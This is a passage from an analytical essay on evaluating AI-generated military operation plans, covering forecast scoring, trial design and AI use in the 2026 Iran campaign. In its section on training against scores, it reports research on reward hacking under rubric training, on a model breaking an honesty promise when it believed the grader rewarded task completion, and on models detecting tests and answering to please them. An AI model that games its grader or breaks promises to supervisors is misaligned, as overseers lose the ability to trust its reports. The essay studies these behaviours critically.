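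Government officials have confirmed that a command was using such tools. In May 2025 Bob Stephenson, the Indo-Pacific Command's director of requirements and resources, said the command was about to bring Thunderforge into the second half of the Pacific Sentry exercise. He said of the language model, "We're using it now for courses-of-action assessment" (Defense One, *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025). He gave no figures for time saved or quality.

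Scale AI advertises a 36 percent cut in planning time alongside an offer of an ebook of results from Thunderforge. A news digest, *Media Monitor* (2026), gives more detail, which it credits to the defence news site Breaking Defense. The digest reports that in independent tests by "a leading defense research organization", planning teams completed *mission analysis* 36 percent faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups. It does not identify the organisation, the number of teams or the people who judged the output.

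If both versions refer to the same test, the advertisement claims more than the test showed. The test as described covered only mission analysis, an early step in planning. If that step takes 30 percent of the planning time, doing it in 36 percent less time shortens the whole process by 0.3 × 0.36, or about 11 percent, though the other steps might speed up too.

The test sounds better designed than a comparison between one tool and a tired crew, because it had control groups and covered quality as well as time. A published report could make it the strongest evidence discussed here, but for now it remains a vendor's claim. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (July 2026) described AI agents as "already proven" in American pilot projects but left "operational evidence" to later papers in the series.

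A test of mission analysis also has to keep the rest of the team constant. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's staff college that compared a staff of 14 students with two students who had AI agents. Two people spend much less time briefing one another than 14 do, so if the pair finished first, team size might explain part of the difference. A second pair without the agents would help show how much.

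### When faster planning helps

Speed is sometimes part of what makes a plan good. A Belfer Center paper on AI agents in war planning warns that adapting too slowly can be catastrophic, and that armies have lost battles and even wars this way. Scale AI similarly argues that Russia could seize ground and split NATO in the first 72 hours of a crisis, without having to win a long war. In that case, even an excellent plan would be useless if it arrived on the fourth day.

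But speed helps only if quality holds, and a poor mission analysis is risky because everything later depends on it. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) warns that an inaccurate mission analysis makes flawed courses of action significantly more likely. A staff that misses a task implied by its orders may quickly produce several feasible options that all address the wrong problem.

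Suppose a division has 24 hours before an attack and follows the Infantry School's rule of leaving half the time to the level below. It has 12 hours to plan, and mission analysis normally takes four of them. Cutting mission analysis by 36 percent saves about 86 minutes. If the division issues its order that much earlier and the brigades follow the same rule, each battalion gets about 22 minutes more than its usual three hours to plan. If the faster analysis leaves out a bridge that someone needs to guard, and the division has to correct its order four hours before the attack, each battalion gets one hour instead of three.

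## Is the missing answer a bigger problem for AI plans than for human ones?

Almost every difficulty described so far would be just as serious if officers had written the plans. Neither Schlieffen nor Napoleon could check a plan against a known right answer, and armies have acted on plans that nobody could verify for as long as they have had staffs. A defender of AI planning can fairly ask why a machine should meet a standard that no human planner has met.

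### The case for equal treatment

According to the parity argument, if an AI plan does as well as a human staff's plan by the standards armies already use, an army can't consistently reject it for lacking ground truth, because that would rule out the human plan too. Those standards, such as experts' grades, doctrine's screening tests and exercises, are imperfect. Nobody can show that a human staff's plan is the best bet, but armies use such plans anyway because waiting for proof would also be a decision, and usually a bad one. If the AI plan does as well and arrives sooner, the army has a reason to prefer it.

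Armies already judge people this way. The US Army War College ends its course for senior officers with an oral examination in strategic thinking. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that three faculty panels gave this examination to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok without supplying the core course materials, and all four passed. The examination isn't a planning test, but the college doesn't ask its human graduates to prove that their strategies would win a war. The staff-college experiment in Small Wars Journal similarly set out to test whether AI could produce mission analysis as good as a human staff's.

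The argument succeeds against anyone whose only objection to AI plans is that no right answer exists to check them against. But the conclusion that an army should equally trust two plans with the same grade requires a further premise, that a grade is equally good evidence of quality whoever wrote the plan. Thorndike's vocabulary test predicted grades in gunnery school, but it would have stopped predicting them if recruits had spent a month memorising the words on it.

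### Training on the score

Developers can train a model on the same kind of standard that later grades it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They had a strong language model use reference answers to write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. An answer earns credit for using the right formula, recommending a safe first dose, and explaining why the doctor should not correct the acidosis all at once.

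The model in training wrote 16 answers to each question, and a second model judged them. In the simplest version, the reward was the weighted share of rubric items that the judge marked as met, much like an MA-Bench score. Training then made answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the version that worked best, the judge read the rubric and gave each answer one overall mark.

The best version of this training beat training on a judge's marks without a rubric by up to 31 percent on a medical test graded with doctors' rubrics, and by up to 7 percent on multiple-choice science questions. The science questions have right answers, so the model had learned more than how to please a judge. Nobody can run the same check on operation plans, because they have no known right answers.

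Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that training against rubrics can also make answers worse. They trained a model on medical rubrics with a fairly accurate judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the untrained version. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

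Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' design caused this. About 90 percent of the weight was for including something, and less than 9 percent was for being correct or leaving something out, so a model could score higher by mentioning more. MA-Bench's rubrics are similarly lopsided, with about 13 percent of their total weight on mistakes, but its word limit would restrain padding.

Training may also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what the grader wants. This is hard to detect, because a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that serves the user's purpose as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

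The researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which a grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents with those preferences swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

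| | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it was not simply less honest. Its behaviour had come to depend far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied by test.

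A planning model trained this way might learn to write the kind of plan its assessors like, such as one straight from the textbook. For military plans, this is an inference from evidence in medicine, science and coding. Military researchers do train planning software against scores. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), for example, reports that training software this way to generate courses of action was difficult, and that combining the method with imitation of existing examples looked more promising. That difficulty is not evidence that the software learned to please its grader.

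Officers also give their superiors what they want. In Vietnam, where captured ground meant little, the American command measured progress by counting enemy dead. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) reports that units deliberately exaggerated enemy losses and played down their own. It cites a later study in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. Those units were falsifying results rather than writing plans for a grader, but a captain at staff college plausibly learns which plans the instructor likes.

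The pressure on a model is much greater, though. In one pass through Gunjal's medical questions, with 16 answers to each, it would receive grades on about 320,000 answers, far more than any officer receives in a career. An officer also has a reason besides the grade to care about the plan, because he or his friends may have to carry it out.

### Picking the best of a hundred

A staff typically compares about three courses of action, while some tools in the Air Force's DASH trials produced hundreds per problem. Choosing the highest-scoring option makes its score misleading, even if the grader is fair.

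Suppose that each plan's score is its true quality plus the grader's error. Both vary independently around an average of zero, following the usual bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The highest of 100 values from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top plan's average score is

1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55

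Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average only half of the winner's score is quality, or about 1.77. The other half is the grader's error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula for the overestimate:

overestimate = √(V × (1 − λ)) × m

Here V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality, and m is 2.51 for 100 plans. With V = 1 and λ = 0.5, the overestimate is again about 1.77. This overestimation is the "optimizer's curse", which *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) credits to Smith and Winkler (2006) and to earlier work by Harrison and March.

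| Plans to choose from | Average score of the top plan | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Having more plans to choose from helps, since the best of 100 is better on average than the best of three. But the scores exaggerate the advantage and can even put the worse plan first. Suppose the machine's plans are on average 1.5 points worse than the staff's. The best-scoring of 100 machine plans would then score 2.05 on average, compared with 1.20 for the best of three staff plans. Its true quality would average only 0.27, compared with 0.60 for the staff's. A fair grader who applied the same standard to both would therefore usually choose the wrong plan.

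An army can partly correct for this by having a second grader score only the top plan. If that grader's errors are independent of the first one's, the new score will average 1.77. Averaging four independent graders from the start works better, because the top plan's true quality rises to 2.24 and its score falls to 2.80. Neither remedy removes errors that the graders share.

The calculation applies to anything that people grade and select, including military plans. But nobody knows how large the grading errors are for operation plans, because measuring them would require knowing the plans' true quality. The table's figures also hold only if the plans are independent. If 300 options are minor variations on one attack, choosing the top-scoring one improves quality less and inflates the score less.

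### One model in many headquarters

The parity argument is about single plans, but an army has many headquarters planning at once. Suppose 20 of them each have a 5 percent chance of mistaking a decoy for the enemy's main force. If their errors are independent, one headquarters on average makes this mistake, and the chance that five or more do is about 0.3 percent. Now suppose all 20 rely on the same model, and there is a 5 percent chance that it misidentifies this kind of decoy every time and a 95 percent chance that it never does. The average is still one, but there is a 5 percent chance that all 20 are wrong together. Anyone grading the plans one by one would rate the two arrangements the same. An enemy who discovered the model's error could also exploit it against every headquarters.

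Many headquarters already share systems. Military Strategy Magazine reports that NATO tested its Maven system across Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. An essay on "algorithmic fratricide" in Small Wars Journal warns that a failure would recur everywhere the same model is running. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that common systems reduce the differences in thinking that help people recognise deception and surprise. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, worried that military users might depend too much on a single untrustworthy tool, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026). These warnings about the effects of sharing are arguments rather than reports of observed failures.

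A model doesn't always repeat its errors. Claude Opus 5 wrote three briefs on one MA-Bench scenario. One failed to name the partner governments, while another named all seven. A headquarters could catch that sort of slip by asking the model twice, but this wouldn't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

Officers trained at the same staff college share errors too, and a shared model is easier to correct. If it mistakes decoys for real targets and someone notices, one update can reach every headquarters, while retraining a generation of officers takes years. Using different systems has its own drawback. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes NATO members running AI systems with different confidence thresholds, so allies may interpret the same data differently.

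### Polish without the work

A well-written plan used to be some evidence of careful thought, because a staff had to spend hours on it. Suppose that half of all plans were careful, and that 90 percent of the careful plans and 30 percent of the careless ones were well written. A reader with a well-written plan could be 75 percent sure that it was careful. If a language model polishes every draft, the reader can be only 50 percent sure.

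The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a case in which officers talked through a brigade's defence for 20 minutes, and an AI tool turned the transcript into a correctly formatted draft order within another 30 minutes. The draft's finished look did no harm because the officers had done the thinking, but a draft based on much less thought could have looked just as finished.

There is some direct military evidence that people trust such drafts too readily. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) draws on his work as a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, where planners used language models daily. He has seen staffs proceed as if coherent AI recommendations were "an acceptable stand-in for decision". He worries about choices going unmade, as when a plan gives every objective equal weight and leaves open which one to sacrifice if forces run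 short. This is one planner's testimony, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the small CADET test, in which neater copies of the same plans scored higher.

People may also rely on these tools most where they are least able to spot mistakes. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports on four exercises at the Marine Corps staff college in which some students had a language model. The students were more likely to use it outside their own speciality. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to consult it when he had to act as a supply planner. In their own fields, students often found its answers redundant. These findings come from surveys and usage records, and the college did not measure whether the plans got better or worse.

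A confident colonel with good slides can also win unearned trust, and Denzel says that staffs were tempted to hide hard choices behind balanced plans long before AI. Language models make it easy to produce dozens of such plans.

### What a machine allows that a staff does not

An evaluator can give a model the same problem hundreds of times and log every prompt and draft. A human staff remembers its first attempt, so it can't start afresh with one fact changed. MA-Bench could include about a thousand machine drafts because they are quick to produce, but it includes none by a human staff.

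Evaluators can test a planner without knowing the right answer if they can repeat the problem many times. Suppose they give a model the invented river crossing 200 times with an 80 percent chance that the reserve is in the south, and 200 times with a 60 percent chance. On the staff's figures, the best choice switches from the northern site to the southern one when that chance falls below 70 percent. If the model recommends the north equally often in both sets, it is not using the estimate properly, and the evaluators can see this without knowing where the reserve is. The experiment on o3 relied on the same kind of comparison, which is impossible with a human officer because an officer can't be copied.

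Evaluators can also check whether a model is learning to raise its judge's scores without giving better answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading a model's answers throughout training with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, although the stronger judge's scores are not ground truth either. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably learning what the training judge scores highly, because a constant bias in either judge could not produce that pattern.

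Bulk testing can miss faults. A model's plans could change sensibly with every change in the reserve's position and still be wrong about how hard the northern bank is to climb. Højmark and colleagues also give examples of models detecting that they are being tested and choosing the answer the test appears to reward. Even so, bulk testing is an army's best way to find faults in AI plans, and an army that held those plans only to the standards it uses for human ones would give it up.

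### How military authors divide

Denzel writes that nobody can prove in advance that the most consequential judgments in a campaign plan are correct, and he means human plans as well as AI ones. Military writers in 2025 and 2026 disagree less about this than about how much of the work to give to machines and how that will affect officers' judgment.

Richards and Arrington are among those more favourable to AI. They want to use it to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while keeping most of the people who coordinate that information and answer for it. They propose trying this in one headquarters first, and warn that a smaller staff may cope badly if it loses its network or a section chief in a crisis.

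Chapa and Cantu think the tools will help only if planning teams reorganise around them, with set points for comparing their work with the model's. Gallitelli supports AI planning but warns against relying too much on numbers. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, wants officers to learn to use AI in simulated planning exercises, with compulsory time for reflection so that they don't simply accept what it recommends.

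Others doubt that the tools are ready, or that officers will remain able to supervise them. An article in Military Strategy Magazine cites experiments by the US Army War College in which language models lacked reliable calculation, real geographical reasoning and long-term memory. Newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses. Better models would not resolve the concern raised by Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, who argue that commanders develop judgment by exercising it, so officers who keep deferring to a machine may lose the ability to tell when it is wrong.

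Denzel is a critic who still found the models useful. At US Forces Japan, the models produced a series of tidy accounts of the command's purpose, and each failed in a different place. The planners concluded that no single account would work, and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities. They used the drafts to find the choice he needed to make, without having to decide which draft was best.

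## Which parts of a plan can be checked against events?

A staff that can't say which of several drafts is best can still find out whether many of the statements in them are true. An operation plan is full of claims, and they become checkable at different times. The invented brigade's plan for crossing its river might include these:

| Claim | When someone can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The northern site is 42 kilometres away | Before the order goes out | Measure it on the map |
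| The brigade has enough fuel to get there | Before the order goes out | Compare the need with the stock |
| The bridging company will arrive by Wednesday evening | Wednesday evening | See whether it has arrived |
| The enemy's reserve will be in the south | The night of the attack, or later | Scouts, prisoners, captured orders |
| Crossing in the north is a better bet than crossing in the south | Never directly | The brigade crosses only once |

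Checks on stocks sound trivial, but large headquarters can struggle with them. The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 showed that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions, according to its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Department of War Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) puts the munitions used at $22.3 billion, two-thirds of the war's estimated cost up to 29 June. ("Department of War" is now a second title for the Defense Department.)

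The arithmetic is simple once someone has the data. If a plan uses 40 missiles of one type a day and factories deliver 10, a stock of 2,000 falls by 30 a day and runs out on day 67. A 90-day plan that depends on those missiles needs changing, even if its concept is good.

Many claims about transport can be checked within days. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that US Transportation Command flew more than 1,500 air missions for the campaign and that technical specialists built dozens of prototype apps alongside its operators. If a command records the planned and actual arrival times of every flight, it can find out whether software or dispatchers predict delays better.

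### Scoring forecasts

A forecast needs a date, a probability and an agreed test before anyone can score it. "The enemy will probably react slowly" has none of these. A common method is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, which is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Here are four forecasts that the brigade's staff could have written down on Tuesday:

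| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridging company arrives by 6 p.m. on Wednesday | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| The river at the northern site stays below 1.5 metres until midnight on Thursday | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| All vehicles are off the approach road by 8 p.m. on Thursday | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| The enemy's reserve is in the south at 10 p.m. on Thursday | 80% | No | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |

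The penalties add up to 1.10, so the score is 0.275, slightly worse than saying 50 percent every time. If the reserve had been in the south, the score would have been 0.125. Four forecasts are far too few to judge a staff by. Even if all four probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, the staff would have scored 0.275 or worse about one time in five.

The score becomes informative over hundreds of forecasts, and a staff can't expect to improve it by exaggerating its confidence. If it believes an event has an 80 percent chance, its expected penalty is 0.16 if it writes 80 and 0.20 if it writes 100. But a staff can improve its score by choosing easy questions. If it added sixteen near-certain forecasts at 99 percent, such as that the river will still be flowing on Friday, and all came true, its score would fall from 0.275 to about 0.055. When a language model is compared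 with a human staff, a third party should therefore set the questions, and both should answer the same ones at the same time.

A long record would also help the commander choose. If events that this staff gives an 80 percent chance happen only 60 percent of the time, the commander should probably cross in the south, since the northern crossing is the better choice only above 70 percent.

### Why good forecasts do not prove a good plan

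Scoring a staff's forecasts of the enemy's position leaves out what the staff decided to do about it. Two staffs could make identical forecasts, then one could cross in the north and the other in the south. They would get the same Brier score, although by their own figures the northern crossing has a 60 percent chance of success and the southern one 50 percent.

Once the brigade has crossed in the north, no event can score the staff's figure of 50 percent for the southern crossing.

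A staff can also accurately forecast the failure of a hopeless plan. If it gives its own attack a 5 percent chance of success and the attack fails, the penalty is only 0.0025. A good plan can also make a forecast score worse. A staff that sees a 70 percent chance of the enemy blowing up a bridge might send a patrol to stop it. If the patrol succeeds, the forecast receives a penalty of 0.49 because the staff acted on it. The staff could make the forecast conditional on sending no patrol, but then it could be scored only if the force sent none.

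A plan can also succeed despite a bad forecast. Even if General Kenney had been wrong about the Japanese convoy's route, searching north would still have guaranteed him two days of bombing.

### Operation assessment

American forces compare a plan with events as they carry it out, a process that doctrine calls operation assessment. The Joint Staff J-7's *Commander’s Handbook for Assessment Planning and Execution* (2011), which supplements doctrine but is not part of it, explains the two kinds of measure that staffs use.

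*Measures of performance* show whether a unit did its task properly. The handbook's examples include a cleared road, $15,000 spent on finishing a schoolhouse, and 60,000 leaflets dropped over a village. *Measures of effectiveness* show whether conditions are changing as the commander wants, for example whether insurgents are less active or mines are injuring fewer civilians. A unit can drop all its leaflets on time without changing anyone's mind. The handbook warns staffs not to link the two measures, calling the attempt "a proven waste of time", and says to examine both together only when working out why an operation is falling short.

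Choosing the wrong measure can mislead a campaign. Joint Staff J7's *Assessment and Risk Insights and Best Practices Focus Paper* (2020) describes how Allied leaders in the Battle of the Atlantic debated whether to count German submarines sunk or Allied ships lost. Their aim was to protect shipping, and focusing on ships lost changed how they fought. If submarines sunk had been the measure, a plan that steered convoys away from submarines would have looked useless, even though it would have looked excellent when judged by ships lost.

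Under the handbook, staffs also compare the actual situation with the plan's forecast for that date and keep testing the plan's assumptions. If a key assumption turns out to be false, they may need a new plan. This is the closest that routine military practice comes to checking a plan against events.

Comparing a plan with events doesn't establish that the plan caused them, as the handbook acknowledges. It is easy to see that a bomb destroyed a bridge, but if a force attacks enemy units while dropping leaflets that urge them to surrender, and more soldiers surrender, it is hard to tell how much the leaflets contributed. A force trying to weaken support for insurgents in a city might repair the power grid, open a hotline for tips and raid the insurgents' leaders in the same months. Support could fall because of any of these, or because of something the assessors never noticed. The handbook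 tells commanders to record their assumptions about cause and effect and to challenge them regularly.

It can even be unclear whether a rise in a measure is a good or bad sign. One of the handbook's indicators of insurgent activity is the number of weapons caches found each week, which could rise because there are more insurgents or because the soldiers have become better at searching.

### A fair trial

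An army could learn whether AI plans cause better results by assigning them at random in exercises. A fair design might run as follows:

1. A human staff and an AI system each plan the same mission from the same documents. An editor puts both plans into the same format.
2. Graders who don't know the authors mark both plans before the exercise, so that the result can't influence them.
3. A coin toss decides which plan the unit receives. Neither the unit nor its opponent knows who wrote it.
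4. The opponent plays freely, trying to win instead of following a script, and the unit may change its plan as it would in war.
5. Judges who don't know the author decide whether the unit succeeded, using criteria fixed beforehand.
6. Analysts count the result under the plan the coin picked, even if the unit dropped that plan after an hour.

The last rule matters because units tend to abandon bad plans, so leaving those cases out would remove the worst plans from the results. The army must also decide whether an "AI plan" means the raw draft or one that an officer has corrected, because the two could produce different results. Afterwards, it should ask participants to guess who wrote their plan. If they are right much more than half the time, the army failed to hide who wrote the plans.

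The trial would show whether giving units AI plans changes how often they succeed against that opponent in that kind of mission, and whether the graders' marks predict success. It couldn't identify the best plan for any one mission.

Distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 50 percent one takes about 780 exercises in total. ACCES teams covered seventeen division exercises in just over seven years, and at that pace 780 would take more than three centuries. Small units fighting in a simulator might manage four exercises a week and finish in under four years. If AI plans raised the success rate from 50 to 70 percent, about 186 exercises would be enough, which would take less than a year at the simulator's pace. The simulator exercises would test only small-unit plans, however.

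The Pentagon changes models so quickly that even a one-year trial would produce results for a model that many users had already stopped using. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon's strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. They add that it has gone from one to eight AI vendors on its most highly classified networks without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them.

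A better simulator would help with the repetitions. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress about Ender's Foundry, a simulation project that uses data from live exercises to develop new tactics and improve how people work with machines. It could perhaps run such comparisons cheaply, though the usual doubts about combat models would apply. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the group of projects that includes Ender's Foundry.

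### Do good-looking plans work when trying them is cheap?

A software agent can carry out a plan, reset its surroundings and start again, so researchers can check whether plans that look good turn out well. Oota, Herrera and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), using ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine.

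The agents, built on the language models DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, attempted all 134 tasks in several ways. A different model, Gemma-4-26B, graded each written plan from 0 to 3. It received the goal, the available tools and the plan, but no information about what happened when the agent carried out the plan.

| Way of working | DeepSeek-V4: grade | DeepSeek-V4: success | Qwen3.6: grade | Qwen3.6: success |
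|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a fixed plan | 2.75 | 55% | 2.44 | 56% |
| Revise the plan after each step | 2.84 | 64% | 2.66 | 68% |
| Split the task into subgoals | 2.72 | 85% | 2.82 | 74% |
| Try several plans and keep the best run | 2.53 | 91% | 1.94 | 79% |
| Give the plan to a general-purpose agent | 2.84 | 48% | 2.76 | 54% |

The study tested whether judged quality predicts success and found hardly any connection. With both models, the success rate was highest where the plans were graded lowest. That comparison is unfair, though, because an agent that tries several plans gets extra attempts.

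A cleaner test is to check, within one way of working, whether tasks with better-graded plans succeeded more often. Oota and colleagues report 20 correlations between grade and success, where 1 means the two rise together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlations ran from −0.061 to 0.181, and 11 were negative. With 134 tasks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.17 to be unlikely to arise by chance. One of the 20 did, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

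This comparison is limited evidence. Most of the grades were close to the maximum, and a narrow range weakens any correlation, as it did for the Navy's combat pilots. The judge was a single, fairly small model, and an expert might have graded better. Oota and colleagues report the comparison for only one of their four sets of tasks. Some agents also barely used their plans. The general-purpose agent followed its plan's steps in order in only about 22 to 27 percent of its household runs, so the plan can't have had much effect on many of the results.

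Tidying a kitchen is also too different from fighting an enemy for the near-zero correlation to carry over to military plans. But anyone who assumes that a well-graded operation plan is more likely to succeed is relying on a link that hardly held where researchers could check it.

The repeated runs also show how hindsight can overstate the benefit of matching the method to the task. Leaving aside the agents that tried several plans, picking whichever method succeeded on each of DeepSeek-V4's household tasks would solve 90 percent of them, compared with 84 percent for always using subgoals. But the subgoal method solved 96 percent when allowed to retry three times, so the gain from picking in hindsight may come only from having several chances to get lucky.

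### The 2026 campaign against Iran

American staffs made unprecedented use of AI in the air campaign against Iran, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, helped forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. Stanley told Congress in May that the technology worked and the question now was how to spread it to three million users. As evidence, he cited the number of targets, the growth in users, and a drop from weeks to hours in the time needed to coordinate targeting.

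These figures describe how much the force did and how fast. "Do not confuse activity with progress", the Joint Staff's paper of 2020 advises.

People disagree about the campaign's effect. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, says the campaign achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. But O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Iran was still striking American forces in the region in late November, along with the few tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement by comparing the result with the goal. The Inspector General reports that the full mission statement is classified and that Central Command kept adjusting the mission after the campaign began.

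Even an agreed verdict on the war would be poor evidence about AI planning, because most of the reported uses concern target selection. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Target selection involves identifying what is at a location, deciding whether to strike it, and ranking it by priority. The first step has a right answer, since a building either is or isn't a missile store.

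On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Breaking Defense gives it as at least 175 people. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved, and press reports blame outdated intelligence, among other causes. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its inquiry. Whatever part AI played, someone could have checked before the strike whether the building was being used as a school.

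Operation planners decide which objectives to pursue, in what order and with what forces, and explain why reaching them would end the war on acceptable terms. A perfect target list doesn't answer those questions. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war went on. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems don't address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory.

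There is little public evidence that AI did any operation planning. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can draft possible courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a newspaper report that Central Command used Claude for "simulating battle scenarios", as well as for intelligence and targeting. The Soufan Center (2026) notes that the details of its use in operational planning are not public. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the analyst Bryan Clark says the military used a lot of AI for strike planning, which he describes as including choosing what to attack targets with and working out how to carry out each attack. That work falls somewhere between targeting and operation planning.

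Investigators can learn more about targeting from its results, because they can examine many individual strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after American forces began using AI, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The rise alone doesn't prove that AI was responsible, since a change in where or how often those forces struck could also have increased the harm.

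Anyone studying the results also needs damage reports that don't depend on the tool being examined. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system can review damage assessments after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. If it misreads the damage, the next list will be based on that mistake. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than whether a person or a machine decides.

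### The records outsiders would need

To learn about the quality of the planning, outsiders would need documents written before anyone knew the results:

- the courses of action the staff considered, including the ones it rejected, and its reasons
- the plan's assumptions and forecasts, with dates and probabilities
- the model's drafts, the instructions it received and the changes officers made
- each version of the plan and of the mission, with the date it took effect
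- the measures of effectiveness the staff chose in advance, and what it later found

With these, a reviewer could score the forecasts, separate the model's mistakes from the staff's, and ask whether the chosen plan was reasonable given what Central Command knew.

Representative Yassamin Ansari's proposed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require a report on AI in the planning, targeting, execution or evaluation of the strikes. The report would have to cover how the military used the tools, how accurate and reliable they were, what errors they made, and whether any system made tactical decisions without human confirmation. The amendment doesn't specifically require the report to include rejected options, assumptions or forecasts, so a report could meet every requirement, and state exactly how often the software misidentified a target, without giving readers any means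 of judging the campaign plan.

Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that in October the ranking members of two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on topics including how long the government keeps AI-related documents. Retention rules matter because declassifying the files decades from now won't bring back drafts and rejected options that nobody saved.
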